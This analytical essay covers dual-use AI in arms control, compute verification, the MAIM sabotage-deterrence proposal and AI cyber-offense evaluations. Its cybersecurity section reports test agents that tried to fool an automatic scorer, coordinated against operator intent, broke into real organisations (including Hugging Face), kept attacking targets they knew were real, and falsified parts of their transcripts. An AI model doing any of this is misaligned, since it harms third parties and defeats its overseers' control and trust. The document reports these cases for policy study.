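Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and ordinary reactors do not need very highly enriched fuel. No comparable measurement separates a civilian AI programme from a military one. The same model can draft a contract and summarise intercepted messages, often without any change. A rival has to infer a state's intentions from its chips, buildings, published tests, contracts and weapons.

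Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into what they call the dead zone, where civilian and military versions look alike and inspections would reveal too much other information. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which Alan Hickey wrote at OpenAI, keeps their scheme but argues that how easily the two versions can be told apart changes as a model moves from raw materials to use. Hickey asks about civilian and military use first because Jervis's older question, whether a weapon serves attack or defence, has no clear answer for a warehouse of computer chips.

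### One model, two customers

Hickey writes about foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He divides their development into four stages: training inputs, the trained model's capabilities, the systems people build around the model, and deployment. One of his examples is a model that plans commercial deliveries and could also plan military ones. Suppose a parcel company uses such a model to route its lorries, and the same country's army wants to use it to deliver ammunition and fuel. The table extends Hickey's analysis to this case.

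| Stage | What a rival can observe | What both customers share | Cost of conversion to army use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data centres, power use, chip purchases | Chips, general data, training methods | Almost none |
| Capabilities | Public tests of the commercial version | Planning and forecasting skills | Low: further training on army data |
| System uses | Military vehicles and weapons, but little of the software | Route-planning software | Moderate: secure networks, links to army databases |
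| Deployment | Some contracts and exercises | Improvements in later versions | High at first: testing, retraining staff |

Hickey rates the distinguishability of a model's inputs as low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power (compute). Nearly all the inputs to the parcel model would be the same for a civilian or a military customer. The exception is the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one job. A rival that found fuel depots and bridge weights in this data, rather than shop addresses, would have reason to suspect that the customer was an army. But fine-tuning takes much less data than the original training, and the rival would need access to the organisation to see it. The finished model is a fairly small file, which an engineer could copy to an army server without any activity visible to satellites.

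The more general a trained model is, the harder it is to classify as civilian or military. A program that handles only one company's depots is of little use to an army, but a model that can replan a thousand deliveries after a flood can do much the same after an air strike. Developers discover a model's abilities by testing because nobody can read them from its design. A rival can test a model that is on public sale but not the version that army engineers have fine-tuned, and Hickey notes that armed forces usually test in secret.

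Hickey rates the ease of telling military from civilian uses as medium for software built around a model and high for hardware, because military equipment is more specialised than the model inside it. Route-planning software on an army network looks much like a company's, and only the user makes it military. If the same model is inside a missile launcher, a rival can at least photograph the launcher.

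Even specialised hardware can leave a rival suspicious that it has other uses. Hickey's example of hardware that reveals a state's intentions is Aegis, an American system that shoots down short- and medium-range missiles. He argues that its narrow abilities let the United States show in 2009 that it was worried about Iran, not Russia, and that Vladimir Putin supported the plan. But Putin was mainly pleased that the Obama administration had dropped a different system planned for Poland and the Czech Republic, and Russia later complained that Aegis launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

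At deployment, the important questions are whether civilian and military versions grow apart, and how much progress carries over from one to the other. Hickey expresses the carry-over as a ratio:

conversion ratio = military improvement (y per cent) / civilian improvement (x per cent)

Suppose a new version of a model cuts a parcel company's late deliveries by 20 per cent. If it cuts an army's late deliveries by 2 per cent, the ratio of military to civilian improvement is 0.1, and the release mainly benefits commercial users. With an 18 per cent cut for the army, the ratio is 0.9, and the commercial release improves military logistics almost as much as the company's.

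In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models were too unreliable for much military work and armies had to test them and retrain staff. Testing and retraining take less effort with experience. Part of his reasoning is also now out of date. He was somewhat reassured that every company making the most advanced models was American, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised officials and developers in the United States. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships in which defence contractors and leading AI companies develop military applications of frontier models.

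The ratio is also hard for an outsider to use. A rival can estimate the civilian improvement from public tests, but the army keeps its own results secret. If the ratio is close to 1, knowing the developer's intentions does not help much, because a rival could be certain that a company had trained its model for parcels and still have good reason to worry about it.

### Visible compute, hidden purpose

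Compute gets the best rating of the three inputs because it depends on large physical objects. When Hickey wrote, only the Dutch company ASML could make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It had few customers, and governments controlled its exports. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of chips, which use so much electricity and water and give off so much heat that satellites and other sensors may detect them.

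A rival that finds the chips must still establish whether they run foundation models, whether they are training a new model or running a finished one, and whether the work is civilian or military. Heat and power use may help to identify a large training run, but they do not reveal who will use the result. The type of chip is a small clue, since battlefield equipment needs durable chips more than fast ones. Intelligence analysis and weapons research, however, can use the same chips as an online shop. A parcel-delivery model and an army's war simulation could run in the same building in the same week and use the same amount of electricity.

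Nuclear inspectors sometimes had better evidence than is available for AI. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by detecting the different patterns of neutrons their warheads gave off. The heat from a data centre has no similar pattern that would distinguish military from civilian use. Some researchers are trying to work out from a model's internal workings what it has learned, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

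### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

A state that wants to know what a rival's data centre is doing therefore needs records from inside it. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) considers how the United States and China might agree to provide them. Under his imagined agreement, each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on listed chips. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with inventories, and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Neither side would have to stop building models. Both would gain warning, which they might want if neither expected a short lead to last, but a state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

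To confirm that a training run stayed below a compute limit, a monitor might ask for records of how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. Those records could also reveal secrets, such as how quickly the country can gather compute in an emergency and which sites do national-security work.

Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse because it can also analyse the records. Harmless-looking totals, combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements, might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems could extract from the same stored data. It therefore releases less, which leaves the other side less sure that nobody is cheating. Politicians who oppose the agreement can point to that doubt and demand more intrusive checks, which revive the original fear of spying.

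Vaynman and Volpe argue that an agreement is possible only if the monitoring it needs does not exceed what each side can tolerate. Under this condition, better monitoring could prevent an agreement. Suppose that checking a data centre requires ten kinds of record and its owner will release twelve. Better analysis then reduces the number needed to six. If the owner, worried about what that analysis could reveal, will now release only five, agreement becomes impossible. If the owner will still release eight, agreement remains possible. Daley claims only that a stronger monitor can narrow the room for agreement, and nobody has measured how often it would.

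Hickey is more hopeful about the same tools. He thinks using foundation models to analyse satellite images and sensor data is probably the most promising way to make a rival's activities easier to distinguish, although he concedes that the models also make false information easier to produce. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a state can observe another by satellite without its permission, whereas Daley's feedback loop begins when a state has to open its own records. But satellite images are least useful for determining what a data centre is for.

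Daley presents the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963 as a warning about the politics. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year on each side's territory, and the United States asked for seven. They ended up banning tests everywhere except underground. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Opponents of a complete ban could also point to a real method of cheating, muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity, and assume that everything would go well for the cheater.

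Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning monitoring equipment and rules that would let a site prove the one fact in question and let its owner check what other information had left the building. Chips might do part of this by using cryptography to confirm how much computing they had done without revealing details of the training. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley accepts that success against a hostile state is still conjecture.

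### What a limit on training compute misses

Even perfect records of training would leave gaps, because compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Training methods also improve. A simple way to see the effect is:

effective training = compute used × efficiency of the method

If a treaty sets a limit of 100 units of compute and better methods then make each unit three times as useful, a run of 50 units achieves what once took 150. A developer could then build the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent without breaking the treaty.

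DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the usual example. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it cost much less to develop than leading American models, and that its developers partly credited better algorithms. The size of the saving is uncertain because DeepSeek's published figures for the underlying model left out earlier research and experiments. Officials in Washington said the release surprised them, which suggests that watching chips and data centres had not given them enough warning.

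Using more compute after training can also improve a model. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and often do better when they work for longer. A state could give an existing model a hundred times as much compute for each question. As Daley points out, this can add capabilities without a new training run, so there would be nothing to declare.

Fine-tuning is the most difficult problem in separating civilian from military use. The large, visible training run produces a general model, and adapting that model for an army happens later and takes much less compute. If adapting the parcel model for ammunition took a thousandth of the original compute, a limit on large runs would not apply to it. A developer could also divide a large run among several companies or countries so that no single part reached the limit.

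Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better chips, better algorithms and distributed training will together eventually let developers go beyond the current frontier without big data centres, but they do not say when. Daley still thinks training compute is worth monitoring in the near term, since a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. Governments could keep lowering the compute limit as methods improved, but each reduction would extend monitoring to more ordinary companies and to more of the commercial secrets that make it hard to accept.

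### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Mistaking one kind of AI project for another matters most if a government intends to attack one kind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the others. They argue that rivals would sabotage a project to build it before it was finished, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from starting one. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

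The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but this proposal has it threaten to act before its rival has used AI to harm anyone. The threatening state must therefore recognise a dangerous project while it is still under way. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts this and calls for ways to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use" so that states do not attack data centres that only serve consumers.

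A civilian AI project can be destabilising. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. A private company that sold office software could do this with no military involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think most leading AI companies are planning for it. From outside, a data centre where thousands of AI systems are doing research may look much like one where they are answering customers.

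Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is close to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. The officials order sabotage, and China retaliates. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new model architecture that doesn't need an unusual number of chips.

Because dangerous projects would be rare, even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 200 large data centres, one of which houses such a project. A rival's spies correctly flag a dangerous site 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary one only 5 per cent of the time. On average they will flag about ten of the 199 ordinary sites. The chance that any flagged site is the dangerous one is:

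0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95) = 8%

For the chance to reach 50 per cent, the spies would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary site in 220.

Agents inside a laboratory might be able to tell civilian from military uses, since they could read its plans instead of guessing from its electricity use. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. This helps their argument for now, but the companies have strong commercial reasons to improve security. Arnold adds that a spy who can check whether a rival is close to superintelligence can probably also steal the research, so the rival may not tolerate the spying.

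David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that MAIM is circular because the threat of sabotage is supposed to pressure states into accepting inspections, but without inspections the threatening state may not know when to carry out the threat. He also thinks the step from acceptable software development to a decisive advantage could be very short. A state might approach that step gradually, automating a little more of its research each month, so that no single month's progress justified an attack.

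Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They argue that frightened states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that talks, inspections and an agreed sequence of escalating threats would make those states more predictable. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes the temptation would disappear without the proposal, but it does not resolve the circularity, because their remedy for mistaken attacks still relies on inspections that may come too late.

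They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it took only days or weeks, as Abecassis fears it might, they suggest drawing the line earlier. They also argue that the line need not be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down its power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the American grid went dark, even if the attacker were unknown, whereas a recursion would be hard to notice at all.

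Their remaining argument is that a state would reveal hostile intentions if it protected its project against sabotage, refused to negotiate and ignored repeated warnings. But a peaceful state that feared espionage could do all three. Its laboratories might strengthen their defences against thieves, and its government might refuse inspections for the reasons Daley gives.

The risk of waiting for better evidence depends on how much a state could lose in the meantime. Peter Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney doubt one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, a state can usually wait without losing much. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a small lead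 into an overwhelming one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that better security might stop covert methods from working and leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government that thought waiting was too dangerous could then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced model there, and risk a nuclear war. They do not reject deterrence altogether, because they think an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and cannot say which risk is greater.

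American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 on paper filters, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Despite this clear evidence of a rival's progress, some senior American officials refused to believe that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw further intelligence. The essay predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and suggests that even its developers' own society might take time to recognise it.

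Abecassis would avoid the problem by drawing the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, which a rival can see much more easily than automated research. But the parcel company needs chips and data centres too, so this line is easier to monitor mainly because it doesn't separate dangerous work from ordinary work. Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

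### What could move AI out of the dead zone

AI as a whole has high integration and low distinguishability, as Vaynman and Volpe expected. Hickey's ratings suggest that treaties might work better if they limited the weapons that use AI models rather than the models themselves. Inspectors can count launchers and large drones, much as governments once counted battleships. They would find it much harder to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could change the software after they left. A treaty could therefore limit the number of armed drones more easily than their autonomy.

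The danger of not knowing whether a data centre is civilian or military depends on what one expects from AI. Hickey considers inputs the least threatening stage militarily, since a building full of chips is still several steps from a weapon. On that view, a rival can tolerate some uncertainty about the building's purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues think the work inside could make one state dominant, so the same uncertainty might be a reason to attack.

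Military AI would be easier to distinguish from civilian AI if military models became more specialised and no longer shared most of their abilities with commercial ones. Small drones already encourage this specialisation, because their models have to run on limited hardware and respond without waiting for a distant data centre. Military planning and weapons research benefit from the same general models that businesses use, which reduces the need for specialised ones. Openly released models make military use harder to detect, because any army can download and modify them without signing a contract that might reveal its interest.

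Integration is unlikely to fall while companies and armed forces keep adopting AI, but inspections could become easier to accept. It would help to have chips that could prove how much computing they had done without revealing anything else. Hickey also suggests a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Governments would test one another's models, starting among allies. This would be fairly easy for models already on sale, but a state whose model could track mobile nuclear launchers would probably keep the result secret, since the launchers' owner would otherwise know to hide them better.

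## AI tools that find and exploit software flaws

An outsider looking at a data centre has to guess how its owner will use the models inside. In software security, the outsider would still have to guess even after fully inspecting the models, because the same model serves both defenders and attackers. This is also the area where AI tools have already caused real intrusions, several of them in 2026.

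### One discovery, two uses

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its designers did not intend, such as revealing a list of passwords. Someone has to find the flaw before anyone can repair it or use it in an attack. Defenders and attackers then both want to know whether it is real. The most convincing proof is an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A maintainer with a hundred vague bug reports will usually start with the one that includes a working exploit.

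Defenders and attackers do the same work until they find a flaw. The defender then has to write a repair, called a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. The attacker has to reach a machine that still has the flaw and usually has to avoid being noticed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the company's GPT-6 Astra model found two zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) and used them to attack the test system. OpenAI says it is now disclosing both to the maintainers, so the work that showed the model could be dangerous also produced bug reports.

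Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish people responding to an attack from attackers. The staff switched to an openly available model that they could run on their own computers.

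### The repair window

Suppose that a flaw in a widely used program becomes public on day 0, and attackers and defenders both start work. The danger lasts from the day an attack works until the day users install the patch:

repair window = day users install the patch − day the attack works

If a flaw is patched before attackers can exploit it, they have no period in which to use it. The numbers below are invented to show what can happen when AI speeds up attackers and defenders by different amounts.

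| | Without AI | With AI, slow installation | With AI, faster installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Day 20 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Patch ready | Day 10 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Users install patch | Day 40 | Day 26 | Day 11 |
| Repair window | 20 days | 24 days | 9 days |

In the middle column, AI cuts the time needed to write both the attack and the patch by 90 per cent. The window still grows, because the attacker saves 18 days and the defenders save only 14. Most of the defenders' time goes on installation, which writing patches faster does little to shorten. A hospital, for example, may have to test the new version and wait for a quiet night to restart its servers. In the last column, the attacker is just as fast, but installation takes 10 days instead of 25, and the window falls to less than half its original length.

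A single installation date is a simplification, since some users update at once and others never do. Suppose that 1,000 computers run the program, and that every 10 days half of those still unpatched install the patch. Without AI, the attack arrives 10 days after the patch, when 500 computers are still unpatched. Their total exposure from then on is the number still unpatched multiplied by 10 / ln 2, or about 7,200 computer-days. With AI, the patch comes out nine days earlier, but the attack arrives one day after it, when 933 computers are still unpatched, and the exposure nearly doubles to about 13,500 computer-days.

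Defenders do better if they find the flaw before attackers learn of it. A head start of 24 days would completely close the window in the middle column. Whether defenders get a head start depends partly on who has the best models first. The British government's AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks (AISI, 2026).

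AI also changes the number of flaws. Developers can run a model over new code before releasing it and remove flaws that would each have opened a window later. In the middle column, where each window is a fifth longer, removing a sixth of the flaws would return total exposure to its original level. But attackers can run the same models over old, unmaintained code, where a window may never close.

### What the models can do

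Most published measurements cover the attacker's side. AISI has tested models since 2023, partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

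Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack needs many in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

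In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would do at least this much better than the earlier one nearly one time in five even if the two were equally capable. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

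A long sequence of steps makes the result very sensitive to reliability. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, then:

chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^32

Finishing an attack 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96 per cent at each step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would require about 98 per cent. A small improvement in the model would therefore double the number of successful attacks. Defenders benefit from the same effect, because security measures that lowered the rate to 90 per cent at each step would cut the chance of finishing to about 3 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attackers can go back and try again after a failed step.

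The simulated networks had no such measures. Nobody was monitoring them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but does not claim to know how it would perform against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing, based on how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure well by how much, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos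 Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process.

Developers cannot easily leave these skills out of a model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that they increasingly emerge as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

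Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

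OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. A company has commercial reasons to advertise a powerful model, but this designation also obliged OpenAI to add safeguards and delay parts of the release. Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra together with OpenAI, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38 per cent), while Sol solved 34 (15 per cent).

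### What defenders have gained

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented case of AI helping the defence during a real attack. An AI system that sorts security alerts picked out the signals that exposed the intruder. Other models then went through more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out the order of the attack, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the operator of the attacking system noticed anything that prompted it to investigate.

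AI can also help defenders find flaws before an attack. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in doing this with recent models. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of whether models could spot mistakes in the settings of its own research platform. Defenders have an advantage here because they can show a model all of their system's code and settings, while an outside attacker has to work them out.

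Attack and defence have not had comparable tests, so the published numbers do not establish that AI helps attackers more. AISI can report 6 successes in 10 attempts because an attack in a simulation either succeeds or fails. There is no equivalent count of attacks prevented because a model found the flaw first. The defensive claims are mostly general statements by organisations about their own experience. This is weaker evidence, but it does not mean that the gains are smaller. The repair window also suggests that finding flaws is not the defenders' main difficulty. If a model finds ten times as many flaws, maintainers have ten times as many patches to write, test and persuade people to install.

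### Tests that became intrusions

OpenAI was the operator that had not noticed. It was testing its own models' ability to exploit flaws when they broke into Hugging Face, and no hostile person had directed them to do so. Over the summer of 2026, AISI and Anthropic also found that models had gone beyond a test and acted against real people or organisations.

OpenAI's test involved tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents obtained some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

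The two accounts of the motive differ slightly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the answers but believed the scorer would reject them. In both accounts, the agents used Hugging Face to try to get a better test result. They did not get one, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check they were worried about.

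Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help the others.

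AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller case, which involved 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm and concludes that the agents were trying to complete the challenge.

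Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's Sol accounted for the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so the gap between the two percentages is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it appears.

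After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found six that had led to intrusions at three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published malicious software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. The models were trying to finish a capture-the-flag challenge and had been told that everything around them was a simulation. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

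Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's 10 in 122 is about one in 12. The gap mainly shows that neither number is a general rate at which AI agents misbehave. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and a very hard task, whereas Anthropic's total includes many runs in which the model had neither an incentive nor an opportunity to leave the exercise.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. That view is reasonable for a model that believes it is in a simulation, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 also suspected that it was on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it realised that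 its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging, but adds that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Later evidence on newer models is mixed. In an OpenAI test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But AISI reported at the end of September that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct if Astra learned to avoid one kind of shortcut but not another. In that case, a good score on a test modelled on a past incident gives only limited reassurance about future incidents.

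None of these intrusions comes close to severe use. The models ran without the safeguards that protect public versions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI believe those safeguards would have prevented what happened. Still, the incidents fit poorly with the idea of a threshold that a user decides to cross, because the people running the tests wanted a measurement and did not intend to attack anyone. Neither making attacks harder for malicious users nor threatening retaliation would have stopped these intrusions.

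### The cybersecurity dilemma

An intrusion can be dangerous even when it does no damage, because the victim has to decide what it means. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies the security dilemma to hacking between states. In Lawfare's summary of the argument, a state that wants the option of a cyberattack in a future war has to break into the enemy's networks in advance, since finding a way in takes time. A state that only wants to protect itself also has reason to break in, to learn what its rivals are preparing. So states enter one another's networks whenever they can, and each sees the other's intrusions as a threat.

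In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan called network intrusion "really useful for defense as well as for offense". A government that is repeatedly breached may break into the hackers' systems to learn what attacks are coming. It may mean no harm, but the other side is unlikely to believe that when it discovers the intrusion.

In Jervis's terms, nobody can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one when a state breaks into another's networks. Access to a power company's network could be used for spying, for a contingency plan that nobody expects to carry out, or for an attack next week. CFR's *Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains that officials who discover an intrusion might dismiss it as contingency planning, escalate, or even strike first. Their choice probably depends on how much they trust the other state, how important the network is, and how much they fear hacking in general.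 The stakes are highest in nuclear networks. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a state could mistake espionage in these networks for an attack on its deterrent.

Autonomous agents probably make this worse in one respect. Buchanan's dilemma assumes that a government ordered the intrusion for a reason, which the victim then tries to guess. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get a test score. When the company announced the intrusion, it did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI publicly identified itself five days later. That delay, though short for a criminal investigation, would be very long in a military crisis. If the same agents had entered another country's electricity network during a confrontation, the true explanation, that a test had gone wrong, would have been hard to believe.

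AI agents leave better records than spies do. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and no intelligence agency would do that for one of its officers. A government could offer such records to show that an intrusion was an accident. They might not persuade a suspicious rival, especially since agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked.

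Accidental intrusions could also become common enough to change what governments expect. As with routine launches of dual-capable missiles, a run of harmless break-ins by stray AI agents would make the next one look less alarming. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also help a state preparing an attack hide its intrusions among the accidental ones. So far this is speculation, because none of the known victims in 2026 was a government that might have retaliated.

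### Whether people treat cyberattacks differently

Buchanan's argument is about what officials infer before any damage occurs. There is better evidence about how people react afterwards. In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey experiment on whether Americans care how an enemy attacks or only how much harm the attack does.

The experiment compared reactions to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks while keeping their effects comparable. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the attacks were of similar magnitude. In the terms of a 2020 Hoover Institution presentation, this favours a "means-based" view of the cyber threshold over an "effects-based" one, in which only the effects of an attack matter.

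Kreps and Schneider call the result a firebreak. Like Schelling's, it depends on the kind of weapon, not the amount of damage, but people seem to draw this one between cyberattacks and conventional war. If leaders draw it too, a state seriously damaged by a cyberattack may be able to avoid a military response without seeming weak to its own public.

The historical record supports the same conclusion. *Deescalation pathways and disruptive technology* summarises decades of research as showing that online conflict between states has not caused the death and destruction that early writers predicted, and does not usually lead to escalation. This is stronger evidence than a survey in one respect, since it concerns what governments did. But human hackers under some kind of political control carried out almost all of these online operations, and most of the operations did limited damage, so they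 provide little evidence about how a government would respond to an attack as destructive as an air raid.

Even if there is a firebreak between cyberattacks and military force, cyber tools may not make the world safer. A government that expects no military response may attack more often, especially with cheap AI tools, and the harm from the extra attacks could outweigh the benefit of the victims' restraint.

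The experiment also does little to address Buchanan's problem, because its respondents were told that a cyberattack had taken place and what it had done. Officials who find an intruder in a network know only that someone, or something, has got in. They may be as patient as the respondents about an attack that is over and still fear one they think is about to begin.

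## AI assistance in biology and chemistry

An AI agent can break into a network on its own because every step happens on a computer. To make a biological or chemical weapon, someone has to obtain materials and handle them in a laboratory. Treaties ban these weapons, but making them takes ordinary scientific skills that AI models now help people with every day. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out that the same information is used to make a biological weapon and to make an antidote or vaccine. The information is therefore dual use in the sense of having both beneficial and harmful uses.

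Much of the help AI gives in biology and chemistry is for ordinary research. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), for example, claims that GPT-5 made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. The worry is that a model that explains procedures, plans experiments and diagnoses failures for students will do the same for someone who wants to kill people, and so lower the skill needed to cause severe harm.

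### More people, or worse harm

AI could increase the danger in two ways. It could let more people cause a kind of harm that experts can already cause, or it could let experts cause a worse kind. A simple sum keeps the two apart:

expected harm = people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from a success

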